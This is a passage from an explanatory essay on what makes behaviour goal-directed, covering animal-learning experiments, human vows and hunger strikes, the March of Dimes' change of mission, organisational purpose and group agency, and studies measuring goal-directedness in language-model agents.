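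Brain experiments also suggest that the two kinds of rat differ internally. When researchers inactivated overtrained rats' infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, devaluation once again reduced their pressing. Nelson takes this to mean that the habit had suppressed the rats' knowledge of what pressing produced, not erased it.

But the test can mislead in both directions. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in a fixed order, which was reversed for half of them. In a single session with sugar solution as the reward, the rats performed each action about six times a minute. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, which should have been too late to put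 them off the sugar.

In the next day's unrewarded test, the first eight rats performed the second action less often than the others did, but they performed the first action no less often. In a further experiment, rats performed the first action less often if they had tasted the sugar again after the illness. Apparently a rat has to taste something to discover that it no longer likes it. Until then it may keep working for the sugar because it still wants it, and an experimenter could mistake this for a habit. Balleine and colleagues attribute the drop in the second action to a more direct process, in which an association between the food and the illness weakens whatever the animal does just before eating. So a drop in pressing isn't always evidence that the rat has consulted a represented goal.

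Dickinson therefore also requires a goal-directed action to be sensitive to whether it causes the outcome. In 1998, he and his colleagues gave rats sugar solution at random times, but pressing a particular lever delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned not to press that lever, but rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing it.

Okasha thinks this requirement is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which of its actions cause what. He would ask instead whether the behaviour is so flexible and intelligent-seeming that no simpler explanation will do. Judging this by eye is risky, and Okasha accepts that it usually takes an experiment to tell. His example is *Portia*, a spider that hunts other spiders. It makes long detours during which it loses sight of its prey, and it seems to scan the route before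 setting off, but experiments have shown that it just follows a rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, likewise insist that claims about what animals believe and want must be open to rejection on the evidence.

### Searching for what doesn't exist

Representation also helps with a problem that behavioural definitions never solved. Rosenblueth and colleagues had explained teleological behaviour by signals from the goal. In 1959, Israel Scheffler objected that the goal-object may be missing. A knight searching for the Holy Grail receives no signals from it if there is no Grail. Similarly, a salmon may swim towards a home stream that has dried up.

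A defender of the soft definition can say that the knight would seize the Grail if it existed and he came across it. This may work for missing objects, although it inherits the usual difficulties about what a system would do. It doesn't work for impossible goals, an objection the philosopher Douglas Ehring raised against Nagel's theory in 1984. Thomas Hobbes, for example, spent years trying to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible. Saying that Hobbes would have succeeded if it had been possible doesn't distinguish him from a man asleep in a chair, because on the standard logic of such statements, anything follows from an impossible supposition.

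If goals can be represented, neither case is mysterious. Hobbes had an idea of the square he wanted, and the idea guided his pen.

Barandiaran and Rama suggest that a missing goal can guide behaviour without being explicitly represented. A migrating bird may keep flying to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, because its navigation still leads it there. They say something similar about a musician who trains in the hope of playing at a legendary concert hall that no longer stands. The bird is the more convincing example, because it can still reach its destination. Something in the musician has to single out that hall from all the others, and it is hard to see what could do this except a thought about the hall.

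Andrew Woodfield went furthest in this direction in 1976, arguing that our core concept of goal-directedness is just the concept of wanting something. Nagel objected that a tadpole wants nothing, but this counts only against Woodfield's extension of the concept to states that resemble wanting.

Woodfield could drop the tadpole case and keep a definition that fits Hobbes, the knight and a moderately trained rat. Kidneys, embryos and bacteria would then have goals only in a figurative sense. Okasha thinks this part of Woodfield's view may still be defensible.

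The philosopher Michael Trestman avoids having to choose by treating these as two different properties. *Implicit* goal-directedness is purely causal and means, roughly, that the system's responses converge on the same result under varied conditions. *Explicit* goal-directedness requires the system to represent the goal. A system's explicit and implicit goals can differ. Suppose a driver wants to get to Newport in Wales but has entered Newport in Shropshire into the satnav. She finds her way round every closed road and ends up in Shropshire. Her explicit goal was in Wales, but her driving was implicitly directed towards Shropshire.

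Trestman suspects that nothing can pursue a physically impossible goal without representing it, because trying to do what the laws of nature rule out takes imagination. If so, Hobbes is not a counterexample to a behavioural account of implicit goal-directedness, since the account was not meant to cover him. Such an account still has to exclude the marble in the bowl. Accounts of both implicit and explicit goal-directedness leave out self-maintenance, and people's represented goals suggest that this may be right.

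### Hunger strikes and vows

Bobby Sands, an IRA prisoner in Northern Ireland, died in 1981 after refusing food for 66 days. He and his fellow strikers wanted the British government to treat them as political prisoners. A nun who keeps a vow of celibacy has no children, though unlike the mule, she may have been able to have them. Hunger strikes and vows of celibacy are about as clearly goal-directed as anything people do, yet the first work against survival and the second against replication.

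The soft definition handles the hunger strike fairly well, provided it covers what the striker would do in other circumstances. He would eat if the government gave in, but not just because the food improved. That identifies the concession as his goal, by much the same reasoning as the devaluation test. Someone who only watched him send back his meals might conclude instead that he was aiming at starvation.

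Bogdan's account of why minds evolved suggests a reply to the hard cases. A mind that can compare possible outcomes and pick one when the goal is food can also do so when the goal is justice or God. Selection favoured this ability because it usually helped animals survive and reproduce, but some of the goals it produces may not. Similarly, rats will press a lever for saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't feed them.

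This plausibly explains where hunger strikers come from, but it changes what the hard definition is about. The program for survival now explains why a person can have goals at all, and no longer determines what those goals are. To find out what Sands was trying to achieve, we have to look at what he represented and wanted, as Woodfield would. The definition now requires only that anything with goals is, or was, the kind of thing that keeps itself going. And the fact that some minds evolved this way doesn't show that no other kind is possible.

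### Habits that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Rama tie self-maintenance more closely to the particular goal by locating it in behaviour rather than the body. A habit keeps itself going because each repetition strengthens the nerve connections and muscles behind it. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but habits also support and constrain one another, and a web of them makes up an agent's identity. The most general goal of behaviour is to keep this web going, and more specific goals are means to that end.

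Their conditions on goal-directed action go beyond persistence and plasticity to cover what the agent does after succeeding or failing. If the action succeeds, the agent moves on to something else that makes sense for it. If it fails, the agent adjusts and tries again, tries another way, or gives up and turns to a different goal. Someone who can't find ginger ale in the fridge might look in the pantry, go to a shop or settle for iced tea. A faulty washing machine that blindly repeats the same cycle for ever does none of these things.

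A mistake that Jean Piaget discovered in infants illustrates the account. An adult hides a toy at place A while a baby of 8 to 12 months watches, and the baby finds it. After at least three rounds of this, the adult hides the toy at place B, again in full view. If the baby has to wait a few seconds before searching, it searches at A again.

More rounds at A make the error more likely, and so does a longer wait, up to a point. A wait of about three seconds is enough to produce the error at 8 months, and about five seconds at 10 months. Babies do much better if they stand up for the search at B after sitting for the searches at A. They don't reliably make the error when they only have to look towards the toy rather than reach for it. This makes it unlikely that they simply believe the toy is at A.

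Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a failure to coordinate an established habit with the goal of getting the toy. The earlier searches have left a motor memory that draws the baby towards A, while a weaker short-term memory of the hiding draws it towards B. The baby is still trying to get the toy. In a related experiment, infants changed course when someone moved the object they were reaching for. Infants also tend to look at the adult after searching in the wrong place, as if they had expected to find something.

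This gives a standard of error that doesn't depend on survival, which is an advantage over the simpler hard definitions, since a baby that misses a toy has made an error even though nothing bad happens to it. The status of the habit itself is less clear, because Barandiaran and Rama write that the goal of a raw habit is to repeat itself but also deny that blind repetition is goal-directed. An overtrained rat that presses for pellets it would refuse to eat seems to fit both descriptions. Barandiaran and Rama could say that a habit has only a rudimentary standard of its own, and that fully goal-directed action requires the whole web.

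Celibacy fits this picture easily. The nun's vow may do nothing for her genes, but it helps to maintain the way of life she would describe as hers. The hunger strike is harder to fit, because a strike that ends in death destroys the striker's habits along with his body and so can't be a means of maintaining them. If staying true to himself until the end counts as self-maintenance, almost anything a person does on principle will count too. Bogdan avoids this problem in his reply by not claiming that the strike maintains anything.

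## A polio charity after the vaccine: goals in social systems

People also pursue goals together, through clubs, firms, armies and charities. We naturally say that a charity is trying to do something, but it is less clear whether this adds anything to saying what its staff, donors and volunteers are each trying to do. A classic case in sociology is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that set out to defeat polio, largely succeeded, and then found another cause.

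### The foundation outlives its disease

President Franklin Roosevelt, who never walked unaided after he caught polio, set up the foundation in January 1938. Its mission was "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against the disease (Baghdady and Maddock 2008, *Marching to a Different Mission*). Roosevelt's former law partner Basil O'Connor ran it. It raised money in small gifts through a campaign called the March of Dimes, and later took that name. According to the American broadcaster PBS, door-to-door collections by local women raised $250 million in the early 1950s, and by 1954 the foundation was receiving nearly half of all donations to health charities.

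In 1954 the foundation tested Jonas Salk's vaccine in a trial involving 1.8 million schoolchildren. It announced on 12 April 1955 that the vaccine worked, and the government licensed the vaccine the same day. American polio cases had averaged 38,700 a year from 1950 to 1954. The Lasker Foundation's *Basil O'Connor* gives 5,500 cases for 1957, a fall of 86%.

The foundation's success against polio hurt its fundraising. Dron (2025) recounts in *Defining preventable birth defects* that the foundation was already describing polio as almost beaten in 1954, and that donations began to drop before the trial results were out. In 1953, O'Connor had asked a staff member, Melvin Glasser, to think about a change of course. The foundation considered causes including mental health, arthritis, geriatrics, the common cold, dental health and juvenile delinquency. It wanted a problem that affected every region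 and social class, so it could keep relying on volunteers and small gifts. Glasser told O'Connor that there also had to be some promise, however slight, that research would one day solve the problem, with "fantasy hope" making up for whatever that promise lacked.

On 22 July 1958, O'Connor announced a programme that covered birth defects and juvenile arthritis as well as polio. Baghdady and Maddock report that the foundation lost donations, volunteers and public support when it broadened its mission, and recovered after it narrowed the mission to birth defects.

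The foundation had also commissioned studies of its volunteers and its public standing from the Gallup organisation and Columbia University. One result was *The Volunteers* (1957), by the Columbia sociologist David Sills. Sills found that most volunteers had joined because somebody, often a friend, asked them. He was interested in *goal displacement*, in which the people who run an organisation come to care more about keeping it running than about its purpose. Sills thought the foundation had largely avoided this. He also thought an organisation that achieves its goal can take on a new one, and that the foundation was well placed to do so.

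### Three candidate goals

Until 1958 the foundation's stated aim was to defeat polio, and its behaviour up to 1955 meets the soft conditions well. When several vaccine trials failed in the 1930s, attention turned to basic research on viruses and immunity, and the foundation later backed Salk's vaccine. It persisted after a setback and succeeded by another route. But a system directed only at defeating polio would have vaccinated the remaining children, looked after the people already paralysed, and closed. The foundation did continue its polio work, but it had also started to look for something else to do two years before anyone knew that the vaccine worked.

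The goal of survival explains this search better. The foundation judged possible causes largely by whether they would keep its donors and volunteers, and it changed course again when the broader programme drove them away. It also accepted that it would have to refuse care to most children with birth defects, because doctors could do little for them. Dron reports that this prospect dismayed its staff.

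Survival can't have been the only goal, though, because the foundation paid for the vaccine that nearly put it out of business. Fear of losing donors if it made no progress could explain why it funded research, but not why it moved so fast. Some scientists and administrators, alarmed by the earlier failures, wanted more work on the virus before a national trial. A charity that cared only about its own future would have had good reason to take their advice.

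The volunteers' aims are a third candidate. Those who had joined to defeat polio had nearly finished the job, but those who wanted to help sick children, or to spend time with friends who were collecting, could do so just as well by working on birth defects. These differences help explain why donations fell and why the foundation needed a cause with the same kind of appeal, but they don't give the whole foundation a single goal. Volunteers can also leave if they stop caring about what an organisation does. Sills argued that goal displacement, bureaucracy and rule by a minority drive members away, and *Voluntary Associations* (Huffman, 1976) found support for this in a survey of a Dallas charity's members.

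A follower of Nagel can accept that the foundation had more than one goal, as *The Concept of Organizational Goal* recommends for organisations in general, or say that it had a single, broader goal all along, such as the health of children. The charity's own history, by March of Dimes, describes the new mission as a continuation of its work on childhood disability. But in hindsight one can always find a goal broad enough to cover a change of course, and children's health doesn't cover all the causes that the foundation considered, which included geriatrics.

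### Beer's maxim

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to organisations, offered a quicker way to settle such questions with his slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". He used the phrase in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*. In *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) called it a statement of "bald fact" and a better place to start than good intentions. He saw no point in saying that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do.

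His own examples were partly jokes. He lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and concluded that the railway network's purpose was to discourage him from travelling by train. He knew this was absurd, but used it to show that observers attribute purposes to systems. His view is similar in that respect to the theory that people project goals onto things.

The maxim is looser than the soft definition because, taken literally, it covers everything a system does, whether or not the system is persistent or plastic in doing it. Popular versions also bring back the intentions that Beer wanted to leave out. In *Systems*, for example, Dash (2024) advises readers to start by assuming that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce.

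Scott Alexander objected in April 2025 on the blog Astral Codex Ten that, under the maxim, a system's failures and side effects count as its purposes. A cancer hospital may cure only two-thirds of its patients because cancer is hard to cure, but its purpose is to cure as many as possible. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry passengers. Alexander also complained that people mostly use the maxim to accuse whoever runs a system of wanting its worst effect.

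Some replies give the maxim a more modest meaning. nelhage (2025) distinguishes two uses. The first describes behaviour, as when an engineer asks whether software actually logs its messages or is only supposed to. The second infers a motive, as when somebody sees an institution do the same harm year after year and suspects that its managers want this. nelhage regards the first use as close to a truism and the second as a rule of thumb that can mislead. Both uses are reasonable, but neither makes the maxim true as a definition of purpose.

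Reddy gives a more ambitious defence in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, arguing that individuals have goals, which are states of mind, while systems have purposes, which depend on how they work. The maxim is a good guide when a system's structure explains its results, but not when the difficulty of the task does. A civil service that rewards caution will be slow however much its leaders talk about rapid change, whereas even an ideal hospital could not cure everybody. This restriction is sensible, but to apply it we have to know what the system would have done with a different structure or an easier task, and we can't learn that from its actual output.

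A third proposal defines a system's purpose by what it rewards instead of what it produces. In *The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards*, robotelvis (2025) argues that Meta's purpose is to keep people looking at screens and clicking on advertisements, because the company judges its employees by this and not by how well they connect people. This definition excludes the buses' emissions, since nobody is rewarded for producing them. But organisations can reward the wrong thing by mistake, or reward a means to their goal. A political party that wants to change the country may reward its fundraisers because it needs money to do so.

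### What a system restores

Persistence better distinguishes a goal from a side effect. We can disturb each effect separately and see which one the system restores. If floods close a road, the bus company reroutes its buses so that passengers still arrive. But the company doesn't try to raise emissions again after a cleaner engine halves them.

The hospital will try to restore its 66% cure rate after a fall, but it won't try to reverse a rise. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander imagines telling the hospital that its cure rate is about to reach 70%, but that it could return to 66% if a certain doctor went back to drinking. The hospital would throw the adviser out. We would expect this reaction if the hospital wants to cure as many patients as it can afford to, but not if it wants to cure 66%.

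The hospital is like the house with the thermostat in very cold weather, when the heater runs constantly but the room only reaches 15 °C. In milder weather the thermostat would let the room warm to 20 °C, so an observer who judged the goal by output would wrongly take it to be 15 °C.

The same test applies to a charity's failures. In 2003 the March of Dimes launched a campaign to cut the rate of premature births in the United States by at least 15% by 2010. The rate kept rising, and in 2008 the charity extended the campaign to 2020. By Beer's maxim, there would be no point in calling fewer premature births the charity's purpose. But the charity responded by working more on the problem, as we would expect if it was aiming to reduce premature births. A sceptic could answer that it was aiming for donations, which a long campaign also brings in. To distinguish these explanations, we would need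 to know whether the charity would support a measure that prevented premature births but lost it money.

Persistence can also pick out something that nobody wants. Suppose two armies are in a stalemate. When one side gets better guns, the other digs deeper trenches, and the front line stays where it is. Together, the armies are persistent with respect to that line, although each is trying to move it. Alexander makes a similar point about homelessness in San Francisco, where some groups build shelters and others oppose them. He thinks that treating these groups as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness only causes confusion.

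A defender of the soft definition could point to a difference between blood sugar and the front line. The body also regulates blood sugar with two hormones that push in opposite directions, but the release of each falls as blood sugar returns to its normal level. An army does not stop pushing when the front returns to where it was last week, and it would keep advancing if its opponent collapsed. So each army corrects towards its own goal, and the front line is where their efforts happen to balance. Telling the two cases apart this way requires information about the parts as well as the whole, so it is no longer a purely behavioural test of the whole system.

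A reader of Alexander's blog suggested another test: whether a system would gladly give up a bad effect if it could keep the good one. The hospital would pass this test. Alexander liked the test but saw a problem. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive. The board and the donors might agree to this, but the chief executive would not. The test gives an answer for each of these people without giving one for the charity itself.

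### Charters, routines and the people who follow them

The hard definition requires an internal program, and the obvious candidate in an organisation is its charter. The foundation's original mission named polio, but it did not determine what the foundation did once polio was nearly gone. People changed the mission in 1958 and formally added premature birth to it in 2005. If the charter is the program, something else must explain why the program changed.

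*Routines* are a better candidate. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter used the word for a firm's regular, often unwritten ways of doing things, such as hiring, setting prices or choosing what to research. They compared routines to genes because routines outlast individual employees and shape what the firm does next. The foundation's routine of collecting small gifts through some 3,100 local chapters survived the change of mission and did much to determine which causes the foundation would consider. It therefore explains the events of 1958 better than the charter does.

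O'Connor led the foundation from 1938 until he died in 1972, so his own wish to carry on would explain the search just as well. But the charity turned to premature birth three decades after his death, under another president. It again took up a new cause and kept its mass fundraising, by then in the form of sponsored walks. This suggests that the pattern did not depend on one man, though two changes of mission are not much evidence.

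The foundation appears to maintain itself, since the national office recruits volunteers, the volunteers raise money, and the money pays for the office. This resembles closure of constraints in a cell, and CLEA suggests that cooperative social systems can be self-maintaining wholes. But unlike a ribosome, a volunteer also has a family and a job, and can resign. If the volunteers are parts of the foundation, it maintains itself. If they are people who use it for their own purposes, they maintain it much as a householder maintains a boiler, and its goals are extrinsic.

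In *Social Systems* (1984), the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that a social system consists of communications, and that people are part of its surroundings. Each communication builds on earlier ones and leads to later ones, so the system produces its own elements. In an organisation, these elements are decisions. O'Connor's announcement in 1958, for example, followed from earlier decisions to have Glasser review the options and to commission surveys, and it led to decisions about which research to fund.

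Luhmann borrowed the idea of self-production, or *autopoiesis*, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who both objected to how he used it. Varela thought it a mistake to describe institutions in terms developed for the production of molecules in cells. Maturana objected that people produce communications, so a theory that puts people outside the system leaves out the producers. This objection is hard to answer, because a letter can prompt a reply but a person has to write it. If people produce the communications, then any system that produces itself must include them, which again raises the question of whether they are its parts or its users.

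Organisations can replicate too. A fast-food chain opens a new restaurant by training its staff from the same manual, and every new Rotary club adopts a standard constitution. People both follow and copy these texts, which are the two uses von Neumann gave the description in his self-replicating machine. The polio foundation multiplied its chapters, but these were more like new parts of the foundation than new foundations, so the foundation, like the mule, did not replicate.

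### Explaining a practice by its benefits

Social scientists have often explained a practice by what it does for a society or group. An attractive explanation of this kind is that the foundation took up birth defects because doing so kept it going. In 1959, the philosopher Carl Hempel examined the logic of such explanations. They typically have three premises: a system is working properly, it can work properly only if some need is met, and a certain practice would meet that need. The conclusion is that the system has that practice.

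Hempel pointed out that the conclusion does not follow, because something else might have met the need equally well. The foundation needed a cause that would attract small gifts, but muscular dystrophy might have met that need too. The foundation might also have failed to meet the need and closed, as many charities do. Hempel thought a stronger explanation was possible if the system regulates itself, but a researcher would then have to say what the system keeps steady and within what limits, and test whether it does.

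The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster asked for more. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), he set out five conditions that a practice must meet before we can explain it by a benefit to some group:

1. The benefit is an effect of the practice.
2. It really is good for the group.
3. The people who carry on the practice do not intend it.
4. The group does not notice the benefit, or does not notice that the practice causes it.
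5. The benefit keeps the practice going, through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

Elster complained that social scientists usually showed that a practice was useful and took the fifth condition for granted. The third and fourth conditions separate functional explanations from ordinary explanations that appeal to what people want. The foundation's change of mission fails both, since O'Connor and Glasser planned it and knew why they needed it. No hidden loop is needed to explain the change, because the people in charge represented the foundation's survival as a goal and acted on it.

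The same issue came up in the debate over Beer's maxim. A reader commenting on robotelvis's post proposed that a system's purpose is whichever of its effects helps to keep it in existence. By this test, the purpose of a bus system is to carry passengers and not to emit carbon dioxide, because only carrying passengers helps to produce next year's buses. robotelvis found this fascinating but warned, much as Elster did, that it is easy to make up a story in which almost any bad effect keeps an organisation going.

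In 1968 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described what a real loop would look like. Something disturbs a condition, the disturbance makes people do more of some activity, and the activity restores the condition. For example, the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski reported that Trobriand Islanders used no magic when they fished in the safe lagoon but a great deal when they fished in the open sea. If danger makes people anxious, anxiety leads them to perform magic, and magic calms them, then that effect helps to explain why they keep performing it. This explanation can be tested, because if it is right, people should use less magic when fishing becomes safer. The loop also has the structure of negative feedback, so an explanation that satisfies Elster will often describe a system that satisfies the soft conditions.

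Competition between firms can create a loop even if nobody responds to anything. Suppose two bakeries start at the same size, but one happens to order flour in a way that wastes less. The savings let it grow by 5% a year, while its rival grows by 2%. After 20 years it has 64% of their combined business, and after 50 years 81%. Its ordering routine has become common because it saves money, even if neither baker knows that it does. The Templeton Foundation, in a call for research on goal-directedness, describes this as an "exploratory" mode, in which individuals often fail but the population as a whole moves towards a goal. Such explanations are weaker when the change is this slow. The price of flour, the ovens and the customers are unlikely to stay the same for 50 years, so the routine may no longer be the better one by the time it has spread.

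The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster's demand for a mechanism was too strict. Before Darwin, naturalists had good reason to believe that birds have hollow bones because such bones are useful for flight, although they didn't know how usefulness could produce them. This is a fair point about evidence, since practices that reliably appear wherever they would be useful give us reason to suspect a loop. But a single charity that changed its mission and survived does not show such a pattern.

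### Groups as agents

The foundation's leaders had goals, but it doesn't follow that the foundation did. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on both to bring about what the second specify. One of their examples is a small robot that looks for fallen cylinders and stands them up.

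An organisation plausibly meets these conditions. The foundation had surveys that told it how its donors felt and a mission that specified what it was to achieve, and it acted on both. One might still think that its "views" are just shorthand for the views of most of its members. List and Pettit show why this can't be right in general. Suppose an imaginary board of three agrees to take up birth defects if, and only if, polio is nearly beaten and research can prevent birth defects:

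| | Is polio nearly beaten? | Can research prevent birth defects? | Take up birth defects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's views are consistent, the majority accepts both reasons for the new mission and rejects the mission itself. The board could avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and accepting whatever follows, but it would then adopt a policy that two of its three members think is wrong. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that meets a few reasonable-looking requirements can guarantee consistent group judgements. To act coherently, a group needs a procedure that sometimes departs from the majority view on a particular question.

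This helps with Alexander's charity, whose board and chief executive want different things. If the charity has a settled procedure for making decisions and carrying them out, its goal is what the procedure commits it to, even if some members disagree. Without such a procedure, it may have no goal as a whole. The polio foundation is a complicated example because O'Connor had so much influence. When one person decides everything, the group's goals are that person's goals, and the other members help carry them out.

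List and Pettit's account doesn't require a group to maintain itself. A committee formed to organise one party can be an agent even if it disbands afterwards. It has a represented goal, and it meets the soft conditions if it finds another hall when the first one floods.

### Prices without a charter

A market can regulate a price without any such procedure. Suppose that when apples cost p dollars a kilo, people in a town want to buy 120 − 10p tonnes a week and growers bring 20p − 30 tonnes to sell. At $5, both amounts are 70 tonnes, and the price returns to this level after a rise or a fall. At $6, growers bring 90 tonnes but customers buy only 60, so growers cut the price to sell the rest. At $4, customers want 80 tonnes but growers bring only 50, so the price goes up.

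Suppose frost reduces what growers bring by 30 tonnes at every price. The amounts brought and bought now match at $6, when both are 60 tonnes. The market settles there and does not move back toward $5. If the market has a goal state, it is a match between what growers bring and what customers buy, at whatever price produces that match.

A public board with a charter to keep apples at $5 would behave differently. After the frost, customers would want 70 tonnes a week at that price and growers would bring only 40, so the board would have to sell the other 30 from storage. It would hold the price at $5 until its stores ran out. The board has a represented goal, and its members could consult the charter to see whether they were meeting it.

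The market has nothing like the charity's charter. The growers want high prices, the customers want low ones, and none of them needs to care whether the town's supply matches its demand. List and Pettit's conditions therefore exclude the market. The hard definition also excludes it, since no program directs the trading, but the soft conditions include it. A follower of Nagel who says that a market aims to match supply and demand will find it hard to deny that a fox population aims at a certain size.

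## A language-model agent: directed behaviour without self-maintenance

Unlike a market, an agent built on a language model usually starts with a written goal. The model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then trained it to follow instructions and complete tasks. To turn it into an agent, they run it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next action.

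Suppose a shop owner asks such an agent to find out why the shop's website sometimes charges customers twice, and to fix it. The agent searches the code, changes a few lines and runs a test. If the test fails, it reads the error message and tries a different change. If a colleague renames the file in the meantime, it looks for the new name. The agent is therefore persistent and plastic within the task, at least as clearly as the polio foundation was.

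In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested plasticity more systematically with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model read a map of a grid with walls and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The researchers then mirrored or rotated the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so it was not just relying on a habit such as moving right.

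In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, so the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a key lay on one of two equally short routes, the agent picked it up 67% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Whatever the cause, an agent can pursue something other than what its user told it to pursue. But the key diverted the agent in only 17% of runs, so this behaviour may be closer to a habit than to a goal. A version of the devaluation test could help tell these apart. Researchers could tell the agent that picking up the key now loses it points, and see whether it still goes out of its way to get it.

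### Treating a system as if it had goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should ask whether it is useful to treat a system as if it had goals. Taking what he called the *intentional stance* means predicting a system's behaviour by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do in its place. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting it from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Nobody could work out from billions of numbers what the agent repairing the website will type next, but the shop owner can predict that it will probably end up with code that charges customers once.

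Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. A triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, and an observer compares two kinds of explanation for its path. A "device" responds by a fixed rule to its own last move and whatever is directly in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route. Both make occasional errors. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

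P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 900 times as likely if it was an agent as if it was a device. Even a 66-step path to a balloon only 36 steps away favoured the agent by about 100,000 to one, because a simple reactive rule would hardly ever reach that balloon. Circling for 25 steps favoured the device by hundreds of millions to one. When the path was random, the probability that the triangle was a device was 92%, although neither explanation predicted the path well.

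This comparison gives no reason to call the marble in the bowl an agent, because "it rolls downhill" already predicts its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, as Dennett recognised, because "turn on the heater below 20 °C" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple. The comparison gives a clear reason to call language models agents, because their mechanical description is enormous, while a description of what they are trying to do may fit in a sentence.

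### Predicting better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but compares the goal explanation with random guessing instead of a mechanical rule. Its measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is defined relative to a *utility function*, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it is pursuing the outcomes with higher numbers.

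A system can pursue a goal badly, so they consider a whole range of imaginary pursuers, from hopeless to perfect. At each level of success they pick the pursuer whose choices are otherwise as random as possible, which avoids building in extra assumptions. The score uses whichever of these pursuers predicts the real system best:

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ (ln m(d) − ln(1/n)) ]

Here m(d) is the probability that the imaginary pursuer m would make the system's actual choice d, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system does.

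For example, suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor can go left or right, and there is cheese at one end. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the pursuer that predicts it best also goes that way 80% of the time, so the average of ln m(d) is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that goes each way half the time scores 0.

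A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would fix this. The score also depends on which outcomes we consider, which is a more serious limitation. Anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the goal of producing its own text would tell us little.

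The marble also counts as goal-directed again if we treat its direction at each moment as a choice between left and right, because it always chooses the bottom of the bowl and gets the highest possible score. Orseau and colleagues can exclude it only because they compare the goal-directed explanation with a mechanical one.

### Ability and effort

A low score might mean only that a system is bad at what it is trying to do. Lee and McShea's persistence scores had the same problem. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to correct for ability:

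GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

The achievable result is what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. The researchers estimate it by testing each relevant skill separately. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, random choices give a height of 15 cm, and the model's skills should give 18 cm. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

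The researchers used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with a typical error of 10%. In another, the models knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task also required them to build the two towers. At each step there was a 20% chance that the software would replace the model's action with a random one, and a 20% chance that it would insert an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task added measuring to the third.

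Most of the eight models, which came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. They usually fell short because they stopped measuring too soon. If two blocks are 10 and 9.5 cm tall, a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 36% of the time, and averaging sixteen readings of each reduces this to 7%. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then took only one reading of each.

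Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence directly by making a tower collapse partway through the task and checking whether the model rebuilt it. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks were generally more likely to rebuild. Adding encouragement to the instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, but not to the level its skills allowed.

These models weren't necessarily less goal-directed, because they may also have been pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A plumber who does a quick job because another customer is waiting may be just as goal-directed as one who takes all afternoon. The scores are also out of date, since the researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025 and current models are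 far more capable.

### Whether a goal can be measured objectively

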